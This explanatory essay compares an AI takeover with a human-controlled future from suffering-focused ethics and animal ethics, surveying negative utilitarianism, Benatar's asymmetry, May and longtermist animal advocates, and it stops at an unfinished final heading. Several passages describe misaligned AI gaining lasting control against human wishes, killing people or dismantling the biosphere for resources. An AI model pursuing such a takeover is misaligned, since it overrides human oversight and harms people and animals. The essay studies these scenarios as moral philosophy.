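# Would an AI takeover be worse than a human-controlled future? Answers from suffering-focused and animal ethics

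## Which futures are being compared, and what would make one better than another?

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) deals largely with how to keep very capable AI systems doing what people want. The worry is about misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their makers or users intended. A powerful enough misaligned AI might cause an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Most writers on the subject assume that this would be worse than a human-controlled future, a long-run future in which humans, or AI acting on human values, decide what happens.

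Some people doubt that an AI takeover would be worse than a human-controlled future, including negative utilitarians, who hold that we should minimise total suffering, some animal ethicists, and some members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Their doubt begins with how humans treat other animals today. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. A civilisation that spread through space with the same habits could cause suffering on a far larger scale. Others who share these values reply that a misaligned AI could cause just as much suffering, or more.

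### Five possible outcomes

“Extinction”, “takeover” and “human control” are loose words, and each covers futures that differ a great deal for anyone who cares about suffering.

The first future is what Knutsson (2022), a philosopher who writes on the ethics of extinction, calls extinction without replacement, in which no humans remain, no new beings have replaced them, and humans have not evolved into something else. A pandemic that killed only people could have this result, and it would leave most animals alive.

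A takeover could kill all humans and most animals, even if the AI were not hostile to them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how an AI-run economy that grew very fast could boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and raw material.

Humans or animals might survive a takeover. Redwood Research's rough guess is that a takeover would bring a 25% chance of human extinction and kill about half of all living people on average. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back. The main reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a faint concern for humans might be enough. Preserving the Earth as a living planet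 would take more than sheltering its people, and storing people as uploads (digital copies of their brains) would take the least. An AI with only slight concern for humans might therefore keep them in a shelter while destroying every wild habitat, so human survival would be weak evidence of animal survival.

If humans stay in control, much depends on whether their values can still change. Value lock-in is a state in which the values that steer the future can no longer change. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses a somewhat looser definition. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they are very unlikely to adopt values outside a much smaller set. A dominant government could cause lock-in by training an AI to enforce a constitution, storing copies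 of the AI in several places, and periodically reloading the original to check that later versions had not drifted. If the constitution contained today's values, the result could be an anthropocentric future, in which animals count for little beyond their use or appeal to humans.

The remaining possibility is human control with values that keep improving. For this debate, "improving" means that people keep revising how they treat others as they learn who can suffer and from what. This revision may be fragile. Forethought suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without anyone heavily steering their values, and that people who could design their successors' preferences might end that progress by doing so.

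### Why takeover and extinction are different comparisons

Suppose an engineered virus kills every human being. In one world it escaped from a laboratory, and in the other a misaligned AI released it. The death toll is the same, but a century later the two worlds may have little in common. In the first, forests have grown over the cities and nobody is making plans. In the second, the AI is still active. It may be building factories and launching spacecraft, and it may be creating new minds, some of which might suffer.

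Judging human extinction means comparing a world with humans to a world without them, but judging an AI takeover means comparing two civilisations. Forethought concludes that anyone who thinks takeover is bad in the long term must believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. Believing that some civilisation is better than none is not enough. Likewise, anyone who thinks takeover would be an improvement must believe that the AI civilisation would be better. Preferring an empty world to a human-controlled one is not yet a reason to prefer a world full of machines.

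Even the first disaster might not leave our part of the universe empty for good. Forethought puts the chance above 50% that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation. If that failed, there would still be around a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle the region. If both chances are set at 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who lives here, and if the replacements did as well as humans, the long-run value of preventing it would fall by 75%. These are one essay's guesses about events millions of years away, but they show that someone who wants an empty universe cannot assume human extinction would produce one.

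The word "human" is also ambiguous, because some futurists apply it to any successors of ours, including machines, that have a comparable moral status. By that definition, an AI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". Here, "extinction" means the end of our species.

### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Much of the disagreement about extinction depends on this distinction. Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic wiped us out. Both say yes, but one is thinking only of the process, with its horrific suffering and some 8 billion lives cut short. This person sees no further loss in the absence of future people, since never existing cannot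 harm anyone. The other thinks that absence may be by far the worst part. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years, and extinction would prevent all of those lives.

The first person holds an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct is bad. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad about the species ending. The second person holds a further-loss view. Its best-known defence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because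 only the second war eliminates the whole human future. Other further-loss theorists point to the end of art and science, or to projects that earlier generations began and nobody will finish.

Another group, the pro-extinctionists, think a world without humans would be better than one with them. Their reasons include the amount of suffering in human life and the harm humans do to other creatures. Torres also applies the term to technologists who want artificial beings to replace our species, though these technologists hope for a universe full of minds, which pessimists about existence do not want.

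The three families differ most clearly about what changes when the last person dies. Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe becomes worse as it kills more people. An equivalence theorist thinks it stops getting worse once nobody is left, while a further-loss theorist who agrees with Parfit thinks the last death makes it much worse. A pro-extinctionist thinks that things get better from then on, however terrible the path to extinction was.

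All of these positions concern the absence of humans, but judging a takeover also requires considering what exists afterward. An equivalence theorist who sees no loss in future people never existing can still object strongly to new minds that suffer.

### Better, good and permissible

One outcome can be better than another without being good, though readers often take "better" to imply "good". In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) holds that an empty world is the best possible world but declines to call it good. On this view nothing has positive value in itself, so the scale runs only from terrible up to flawless. An empty world is flawless, but a world of completely untroubled lives would be too, so a person can hold this view without treating emptiness as the only ideal.

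Whether anyone may bring the outcome about is a separate question. Knutsson starts from the view that extinction would be less bad than continued existence and asks which acts that view would permit. He defends ordinary acts, such as arguing that governments should spend less on space colonisation and more on preventing violence, and leaves killing everyone out of the discussion. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, likewise accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children, and rejects what he calls "killing-extinction". Apart from a few fringe radicals, pro-extinctionists agree with him that mass murder is wrong. An argument that a future would be better therefore does not by itself establish that it would be good, or that someone may act to produce it.

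### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risk

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, who both hold such views, say that a view can be more or less suffering-focused, and that these views are usually concerned mainly with severe suffering and much less with mere discomfort.

The best-known member is negative utilitarianism, and an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka shows how its versions differ. Suppose we could create either a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache, or nothing. Strong negative utilitarians count only the suffering, so they must prefer nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Weak negative utilitarians give happiness some value but give suffering extra weight. Even if they counted each unit of pain a thousand times over, billions of ecstatic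 lives would easily outweigh a toothache. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* page describes a threshold view between these two, on which some amount of suffering is so great that no happiness can outweigh it, while lesser amounts can be outweighed. A defender of this view would accept the world with the toothache. But if the one person instead faced prolonged torture that exceeded the threshold, no number of happy people could make the world worth creating.

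Many suffering-focused views are not utilitarian. Some combine a strong duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy, so a person could think a future without humans would be less bad and still regard killing as forbidden. Ohlsson, whom Knutsson and Vinding cite, proposed an absolute rule against benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die or suffer unbearably as a result. DiGiovanni also describes a related view, the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry may care as much about making existing people happy as about relieving their pain, but will still worry far more about miserable future populations than about happy ones that never exist.

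People with these values pay particular attention to suffering risks, or s-risks. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Today's factory farms cause suffering on a vast scale, but they do not meet the definition because that suffering is already part of the total an s-risk would have to exceed.

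A future can contain suffering on an astronomical scale even if most of the lives in it are happy. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a thousand of them lived in agony, that would be 10^22 minds, more than a trillion times the number of people alive today. They call this an astronomical suffering outcome. In a net suffering outcome, predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational one, this holds across everyone who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept astronomical suffering if it came with even more happiness, but would always want to avoid the pan-generational outcome. A strong negative utilitarian would regard all three as disasters.

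### Which animals are at stake

Farmed animals exist because people breed them, so their numbers follow human demand. DiGiovanni puts the number at 70 billion a year, excluding fish. In 1970 it was at least 10 billion.

Wild animals do not depend on human demand. They suffer from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites and predation, which is called wild-animal suffering. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of those young die soon after birth. What would happen to these animals without humans is an open question. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* points out that even the articles that come closest to the topic, by Brian Tomasik and Stijn Bruers, do not map out these animals' possible futures after humans.

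Future animals are the hardest to count, because their existence depends on decisions nobody has made yet. They include animals on farms not yet built, wildlife that settlers might carry to other planets, and creatures inside detailed simulations of evolution. The simulated creatures would be digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. If they could, component processes inside a larger AI system, called suffering subroutines, might also suffer.

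The table sets the five outcomes against the beings who could exist to suffer in each.

| Outcome | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals | Future animals and digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successor | None | Few or none once their keepers are gone | Yes, unless the same disaster kills them | Descendants of wild animals; no digital minds |
| Takeover that kills humans and most animals | None | Few or none | Few or none | Any that the AI creates |
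| Takeover that leaves humans or animals alive | Possibly, perhaps in shelters or as uploads | Possibly | Possibly | Any that the AI creates or allows |
| Human control, today’s values locked in | Yes | Yes, while people want animal products | Yes, where habitats remain | Possibly, on Earth, in space and on computers |
| Human control, values keep improving | Yes | Depends on what people come to value | Yes, perhaps with human help | Depends on what people come to value |

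## Does minimising suffering favour a world without humans?

The simplest argument for preferring a world without humans comes from strong negative utilitarianism, on which happiness cannot make up for suffering at all. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only suffering counts, so one future is better than another if it contains less suffering.
2. Any future with feeling beings in it will contain some suffering.
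3. A future with no feeling beings contains none.
4. Therefore, a future with no feeling beings is better than any future that has them.

Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 2 is a fairly safe prediction, because even if our descendants eventually abolished pain, people and animals would suffer in the meantime. Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. But the conclusion is about all feeling beings, not just humans, so applying it to human extinction or an AI takeover requires another premise about what happens to the other feeling beings.

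### The benevolent world-exploder

This argument entered English-language philosophy as an objection to Karl Popper, who had proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* to replace the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on Popper's principle the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought that this "benevolent world-exploder" would be acting wickedly. Ordinary utilitarians can explain why by pointing to the happiness the weapon would destroy, but strong negative utilitarians cannot, because they don't count lost happiness.

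Popper may never have held the view that Smart attacked. Toby Ord (2013) notes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper proposed minimising suffering as one of three practical principles for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart's answer was that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and there is no long run after the explosion. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, later argued that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in this sense.

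Another problem with the example is that Smart's weapon kills only humans, while negative utilitarianism counts the suffering of every creature that can suffer, as Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans and their farms account for 40 units of suffering a year and wild animals for 100. If humans vanished and wildlife spread over the abandoned land until its suffering reached 150, the total would rise from 140 to 150, and the ruler would have a duty not to use the weapon. Mogensen concludes that negative utilitarianism favours the extinction of all beings with a welfare. Without a further argument about animals, it favours human extinction only as part of that wider extinction.

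### Does traditional utilitarianism do any better?

People who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's example often prefer traditional utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise happiness minus suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that this theory also requires killing everyone in some circumstances. Suppose someone could painlessly kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with new ones, perhaps machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the existing world were a paradise without suffering, worth 1,000 units of well-being, and its replacement were worth 1,001. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this replacement problem in 1984, but Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite Smart's example.

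A traditional utilitarian might answer that their theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson thinks this claim is too vague to assess without a way to count situations, and in some cases only the traditional theory requires it. Suppose Earth's inhabitants have 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and the beings who would replace them would have 300 and 120. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 60 to 180, so a traditional utilitarian should kill and replace everyone, while a negative utilitarian should refuse because suffering would triple.

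Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional theory's implication the more objectionable of the two. He argues that people accept some killing that prevents something worse, such as putting down a badly injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder, but that killing people to make room for happier ones has no such precedent. This argument is less persuasive than it first looks, because the injured animal is better off dead and the would-be murderer is a threat, while most of the people Smart's weapon would kill are not in agony, are attacking nobody and want to go on living.

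The two theories also differ in Smart's original case, where the ruler replaces nobody. If the lives ahead are happy on balance, traditional utilitarianism forbids using the weapon and strong negative utilitarianism does not. That balance depends partly on animals. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave 3 and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave −8. If Shields is closer to the truth, and most wild animals do badly too, the world's total welfare could be below zero. A traditional utilitarian would then also have reason to prefer an empty world.

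Knutsson's parity therefore supports his limited claim that cases like Smart's give no reason to choose traditional over negative utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who opposes the negative theory, concedes that many common objections to it have counterparts against the traditional one, and so looks for new objections that do not. But someone who thinks that killing everyone would be wrong in both cases can reject both theories. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, similarly defend their own side by arguing that the objection, if it succeeds, defeats one strong theory but not the suffering-focused views that prohibit destruction. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on needs rather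 than on pleasure and pain, so that it no longer demands an end to all sentient life.

### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar's case for extinction does not assume that happiness is worthless. The core of the argument, which Benatar (2006) sets out in *Better Never to Have Been*, compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
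|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar explains in *Every Conceivable Harm* that absent pain and absent pleasure are asymmetric. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. "Good" here means better than the pain would have been. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding pain. Existing has no advantage over never existing, because nobody misses the pleasure, so existence is worse however much pleasure a life contains. Benatar applies the same reasoning to all conscious life, which would include animals.

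Benatar accepts the table mainly because it explains judgements many people already share. Most philosophers who write on the subject think we have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. Parents can regret having a suffering child for that child's sake, but nobody can regret being childless for the sake of a happy child who never existed. We are also sad for people who suffer in distant places, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands.

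The main objection is that the table misuses the word "good". Bradley set out to identify the argument's most fundamental problem in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (2010), and argues in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2013) that goodness and betterness are conceptually linked, so a pleasure cannot be good in itself and yet no better than its absence. Benatar replies that an absence can be worse only for someone who exists to be deprived. The dispute is then about whether calling a pleasure good commits us to ranking it above nothing, or only above a state in which some actual person goes without it.

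Mogensen raises a problem that remains even if every cell of the table is correct. Compare three possibilities for one person:

- never existing;
- a gentle life, with 1 unit of pleasure in each of two periods and no pain;
- a fuller life, with 5 units of pleasure in the first period and mild suffering of −1 in the second.

Benatar says that we should be indifferent between a wholly painless life and never existing. But a life with slight pain and more pleasure seems better than the painless one, because the extra pleasure more than makes up for the pain. It must then also be better than never existing, or at least no worse, and Benatar's conclusion is false. To avoid this, Benatar would have to deny that anyone can ever gain by accepting some pain now for greater happiness later, which is hard to believe of anyone who has enjoyed climbing a mountain. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*,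 also accepts that there is an asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better.

### Dying-extinction and killing-extinction

Benatar contrasts killing-extinction with dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and the last generation dies naturally. His asymmetry compares existing with never having existed, so it gives no reason to end a life that has already begun. He also thinks death is bad for the person who dies, because it annihilates the person and takes away their future goods.

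Leak (2026) argues in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* that neither reason fits Benatar's further claim that nearly all lives go very badly, because if that claim were true, death would take away more bad than good. But this argument is about whether death is good or bad for the person who dies, and it does not settle whether anyone may kill. A person's refusal to consent can make killing them wrong, whatever an outsider thinks of their quality of life.

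Even a peaceful end to humanity would cause harm. Torres notes that Benatar worries about the last generation, whose lives might be so miserable that creating some new people to ease the decline could be justified. Benatar calls this phased extinction. A takeover in which AI systems killed everyone would be a killing-extinction, which Benatar's argument does not support.

### When the verdict depends on the weight of suffering

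Whether weak negative utilitarians prefer an empty world depends on how much extra weight they give to suffering. For example, if a human-controlled future contained 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and the suffering were multiplied by a weight *w*, that future would be worth 1,000 − 50*w* and an empty world would be worth 0. Traditional utilitarians use a weight of 1, which gives the human-controlled future a value of 950. The two futures tie at a weight of 20, and above that the empty one is better. Two people who agree on every fact about this future could therefore disagree about whether it should exist, if one sets the weight at 15 and the other at 25.

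On a threshold view, the verdict depends on whether the 50 units include any suffering too severe for happiness to outweigh. A large and long future would almost certainly contain some, so in practice threshold views will often lead to the same verdict as strong negative utilitarianism. But unlike a strong negative utilitarian, a threshold theorist could welcome a future that had abolished torture but still had toothaches.

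One might expect the Asymmetry, on which miserable lives make the world worse and happy ones do not make it better, to favour an empty world too. Among billions of future people some would be miserable, and nothing would count on the other side. Mogensen thinks this inference fails, and shows why with three populations:

| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
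| World B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B adds two lives worth living to A. On the Asymmetry, this makes things neither better nor worse, so A is not better than B. C seems better than B, because the second person loses 2 units and the third gains 4. If A were better than C, it would also have to be better than B, which it is not. So A is not better than C, even though C contains a miserable life that A lacks. Adding happy lives can therefore cancel out something bad, even if those lives have no positive value of their own. It can also cancel out something good in the same way. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry may therefore be unable to show that either extinction or survival would be better.

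Some views set a threshold for happiness instead of suffering. Mogensen describes a version of total utilitarianism that ranks worlds first by higher goods, such as creativity and understanding, and uses lower pleasures and pains only to break ties. On this view, one excellent human life could outweigh any number of lives that are barely not worth living. Mogensen suggests that the average American broiler chicken's life might be one of these, in which case even the nearly 9 billion broilers that American farms produced in 2007 would not count decisively against humanity. This defence works only if chickens' lives are just slightly bad, but Shields scores them at −8 out of −10.

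### From an empty world to an AI takeover

If the original argument succeeds, a world with no feeling beings would be better than any inhabited one. To conclude from this that an AI takeover would be better than a human-controlled future, we must also assume that the takeover would leave no feeling beings, and it might leave some.

The premise could fail in several ways. Humans or animals might survive. The AI might be able to suffer, or it might create digital minds that do. Knutsson treats AI as a special case among the possible causes of extinction because an AI that spread beyond Earth to gather resources might create vastly more sentient beings than it had killed. Knutsson takes this risk as a reason for negative utilitarians to think that extinction through AI would not minimise suffering. How much suffering such an AI would cause is a separate question, and any estimate is very uncertain.

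The next table shows the human-controlled future from the earlier example alongside an invented AI civilisation with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering.

| Weight on suffering | Human-controlled future | AI civilisation | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 80 | 0 |
| 25 | −250 | −400 | 0 |
| 40 | −1,000 | −700 | 0 |

At a weight of 25, the empty world ranks above the human-controlled future, which ranks above the takeover. Someone with these values could sincerely wish that the universe were empty and still have good reason to oppose a misaligned AI. Above a weight of 30, the takeover ranks above the human-controlled future, but only because the AI civilisation contains less suffering in this example. If it contained 80 units instead of 20, even a strong negative utilitarian would rank the takeover last.

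An AI takeover that would probably leave nobody who can suffer might not be worth the risk either. Suppose a human-controlled future would contain 50 units of suffering, while a takeover has a 90% chance of leaving nobody who can suffer and a 10% chance of leading to 1,000 units. The expected suffering from takeover is 100 units, twice as much as under human control. A negative utilitarian defending takeover therefore has to compare the suffering in possible AI and human civilisations, including unlikely ones, and the premises about an empty world don't help with that comparison.

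### What pro-extinctionists would make of superintelligence

Torres also considers what pro-extinctionists would think if an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, caused human extinction. In one scenario, the AI persuades everyone that Benatar is right. People freely stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. According to Torres, most pro-extinctionists would call this outcome very good, especially if the AI otherwise had little effect on the environment.

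In another scenario, the AI kills everyone. Torres expects most pro-extinctionists to agree with almost everyone else that the process would be terrible and that we should do whatever we can to prevent it. They would still consider the world better once humans were gone, because human misery, pollution and the destruction of other species by humans would have ended.

This judgement covers the absence of humans, but not everything a surviving AI might do. The AI's actions would affect each of Torres's three reasons for pro-extinctionism differently. Philosophical pessimists, who think that existence itself is bad, would be dismayed by an AI that filled space with new minds. People who are pessimistic because there is so much poverty, violence and disease today would need to know whether the new minds lived any better. Environmentalists who want humans gone for the sake of other species would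 gain nothing from an AI that dismantled the biosphere for raw material.

Nearly all pro-extinctionists reject killing because they accept what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction is bad at least insofar as it makes people suffer or die early against their will. Many also explicitly reject methods that violate people's rights or autonomy. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist group that asks people to stop having children, has the motto "May we live long and die out." Torres also thinks that killing everyone could be worse than the death toll alone suggests, because of the despair it could cause. In an ordinary disaster, people can take comfort in the thought that others will carry on, but people who knew that everyone was about to die would lose that comfort.

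A strict negative utilitarian cannot rely on all of these reasons, because on that view the right act is whichever one leaves the least suffering, and rights and consent matter only through their effects on suffering. Some utilitarians reply that a good person would develop a character that refuses to kill, since such people usually do more good. Knutsson finds this reply unsatisfactory because the theory would still count killing everyone as right whenever it minimised suffering. A negative utilitarian who wants to rule out killing everyone on principle has to add something to the theory, such as a right to life.

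## Do animal ethicists think human extinction would be better for animals?

Few animal ethicists have said directly whether human extinction would be good or bad, and those few disagree. Todd May thinks it might make the world better. David Benatar thinks that the sooner it comes the better, other things being equal. Gary O'Brien thinks it could leave wild animals worse off. None of these three philosophers relies on strong negative utilitarianism.

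### A tragedy that might be a good thing

In the New York Times essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, May (2018) asks whether it would be a tragedy if the planet no longer contained human beings. This question is about Being Extinct, so May sets aside how bad the process would be. May also sets aside whether humans deserve to die out, and tentatively concludes that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing.

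The case for calling human extinction good begins with three ways in which humans harm animals. Climate change is devastating ecosystems. The growing human population is taking over land that would otherwise be intact. Factory farming brings huge numbers of animals into lives of misery and then slaughters them, often barbarically. May expects all of this to continue and probably increase. Nature is violent too, but May thinks no other predator does harm nearly as deep or as widespread.

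May weighs this against what only humans bring to the planet, such as art, science and an advanced capacity for wonder. May argues that the world loses something when art and science end, even if nobody is left to miss them, since people take them up because they find them good. In the terms used earlier, May is therefore a further-loss theorist, but thinks the gain to animals might be greater than the loss.

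To compare the two, May asks how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. If a bomb went off in the Louvre, few would rescue the paintings before the visitors. If art is worth so few human lives, it can hardly justify the suffering of billions of animals, unless animals matter vastly less than people. Extinction would still be a tragedy in the theatrical sense because humanity, like King Lear, would have done serious wrong and helped cause its own downfall, but would deserve sympathy.

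The Shakespeare example may not show how much the plays are worth. Most people would refuse to kill someone for the plays, however valuable they are, because killing an innocent person is wrong. The Louvre example avoids this problem, since the rescuers kill nobody, but it still compares lives only with works of art. The essay's list of what would be lost leaves out the ordinary happiness of billions of people. May's later book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, adds it, according to a review in Publishers Weekly.

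More importantly, May's essay does not cover what happens to wild animals once humans are gone. The verdict on extinction depends on this, as it does with Smart's world-exploder.

The argument also depends on May's prediction that people will not change. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018), a reply to the essay, asks why humans should not simply stop destroying the world. If factory farming ended, much of May's case would no longer hold. May's book gives more attention to this possibility. Its opening, quoted on the blog Delight Springs (2026), still suggests that the world might be better off without us and that "maybe that's not so crazy". But the publisher's description, on NetGalley's *Should We Go Extinct?* page, lists reforms that May considers, including an end to factory farming, less scientific testing on animals and a smaller human population. It also expresses the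 hope that everyone might one day agree that we should not go extinct. ASLE's *Should Humans Go Extinct?*, a podcast interview, presents the question as a thought experiment on which May does not take a side.

Even in 2018, May did not conclude that people now alive should die, because they have much to lose, unlike people who are never conceived. An AI takeover that killed everyone would therefore cause a harm that May's case for extinction does not cover.

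### Benatar's misanthropic argument

Benatar's asymmetry concerns the harm that existence does to the person who comes into existence. A separate argument concerns the harm that this person will do to others. Benatar calls it misanthropic, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* entry gives it as follows:

1. If a species does enormous harm by making others suffer and die, and will probably go on doing so, we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of it.
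2. Humans are such a species.
3. Therefore, we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty holds unless there is a good enough reason to act otherwise. Benatar (2015, *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*) thinks people very rarely, if ever, have such a reason.

The evidence for premise 2 includes genocide, torture, pollution and the treatment of animals. By Benatar's count, people slaughter over 63 billion land animals a year for food and kill about 104 billion aquatic animals for food and other uses. Fishing fleets catch another 5 billion sea animals they do not want, and laboratories experiment on at least 115 million animals. The average meat eater accounts for the deaths of at least 1,690 animals over a lifetime, or about 27 a year.

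To support premise 1, Benatar imagines people breeding a new kind of animal as destructive as humans. Almost everyone would condemn the breeders, even if some of the animals turned out to be harmless. The premise requires only that we not create such animals ourselves, not that we kill them or stop other people from breeding them. The same reasoning would count against building an AI that its makers expected to do harm on this scale.

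One objection to the duty not to have children is that humans may do enough good to override it. Benatar replies that the good would have to make up for the harm to animals as well as to people, and he doubts that saving two lives would make up for one violent murder. He adds that benefits to future generations don't count, since those generations would not exist if people followed the duty. This last reply works for humanity as a whole, but not for a couple deciding whether to have a child. Other people will go on having children whatever the couple does, and the couple's child could help those children and might also help close factory farms whose animals would otherwise have suffered.

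A more general difficulty is that the harm a species does may not settle whether its members should exist. Members differ, and a child who grows up vegan will cause far fewer deaths than the average person, although vegans damage the environment too, as Big Think notes in its account of Benatar's essay. People can also change how they behave, which Benatar's imagined animals presumably cannot. Someone who accepts a duty to prevent the harm could campaign against factory farms instead of remaining childless.

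The argument also leaves out what would happen in the species' absence. Wolves cause a great deal of pain and death, so premise 1 seems to count against breeding them for release. But if deer without wolves multiplied until they starved, keeping the wolves out would not spare the deer much. To judge human extinction, we would likewise want to know what would happen to wild animals without humans.

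Big Think quotes Benatar as writing that if the anti-natalist arguments are correct, it would be better for humans to die out sooner, "all things being equal", because this would avoid more suffering. That condition may not hold if we also consider wild animals.

### Keeping humans and changing what they do

Other writers who share May's concern for animals want to improve the future that humans are shaping. They work within longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, and they criticise other longtermists for thinking almost entirely about people.

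*Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) describes how the treatment of animals could get worse. Each year, humans already kill over 80 billion land vertebrates, about 2 trillion aquatic vertebrates and perhaps tens of trillions of invertebrates. A larger human population might eat more meat, and farmers are already turning to smaller animals, which means more deaths for the same amount of food. Even if animal farming shrank, the total number of animals killed would keep rising for as long as farming continued.

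Each animal might also suffer more. Biologists could redesign animals in ways that leave them in chronic pain, which already afflicts some dogs and broiler chickens. They might try to reduce an animal's capacity for pain and fail without noticing. They might one day build sentient organisms from inert material, and these could be so unfamiliar that nobody would recognise their suffering.

Humans could increase wild-animal suffering through indifference. Horta and Rozas expect global warming to open cold regions to many more land animals, especially fast-breeding species whose young mostly die early. Space travel could also spread suffering beyond Earth. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying microscopic animals called tardigrades crashed on the Moon. The tardigrades could not have thrived there, but microbes that reached a more hospitable place might eventually evolve into animals that suffer.

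Horta and Rozas take no position on whether animals would be better off without humans, although nearly all of these dangers require humans. They mention human survival only as one goal that some longtermists have. Their own aim is to spread concern for all sentient beings, and they warn against assuming that moral progress will happen without people promoting that concern. Human extinction would end animal farming, but also the rescue work and vaccination programmes that already help some wild animals and might one day help many more.

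Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, do not judge human extinction either, but they discuss when preventing lives is better than improving them. Suppose 1,000 animals will each have a life worth −5. Preventing those lives raises the total from −5,000 to 0, while improving each life to +5 raises it to +5,000. Browning and Veit therefore prefer to remove the causes of suffering wherever possible, and would reduce the number of wild animals only if there were no way to help them. They are more willing to stop breeding animals for factory farms, because those lives probably contain much more suffering than pleasure and ending the practice looks feasible. A strong negative utilitarian would consider the two options in the example equally good, since neither leaves any suffering.

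Browning and Veit think the most promising approach is to change human values before they become fixed. They consider this especially urgent if people are about to build powerful AI systems, because the values those systems receive could affect animals for a very long time. One objection is that people today may care about animals more than ever, yet the treatment of animals is at its worst. Browning and Veit answer that the human population has grown and intensive farming has spread, and that animals would probably be treated even worse if attitudes had not improved. That may well be right, but it also means that better attitudes have so far not been enough to offset growing demand.

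### O'Brien's case for human survival

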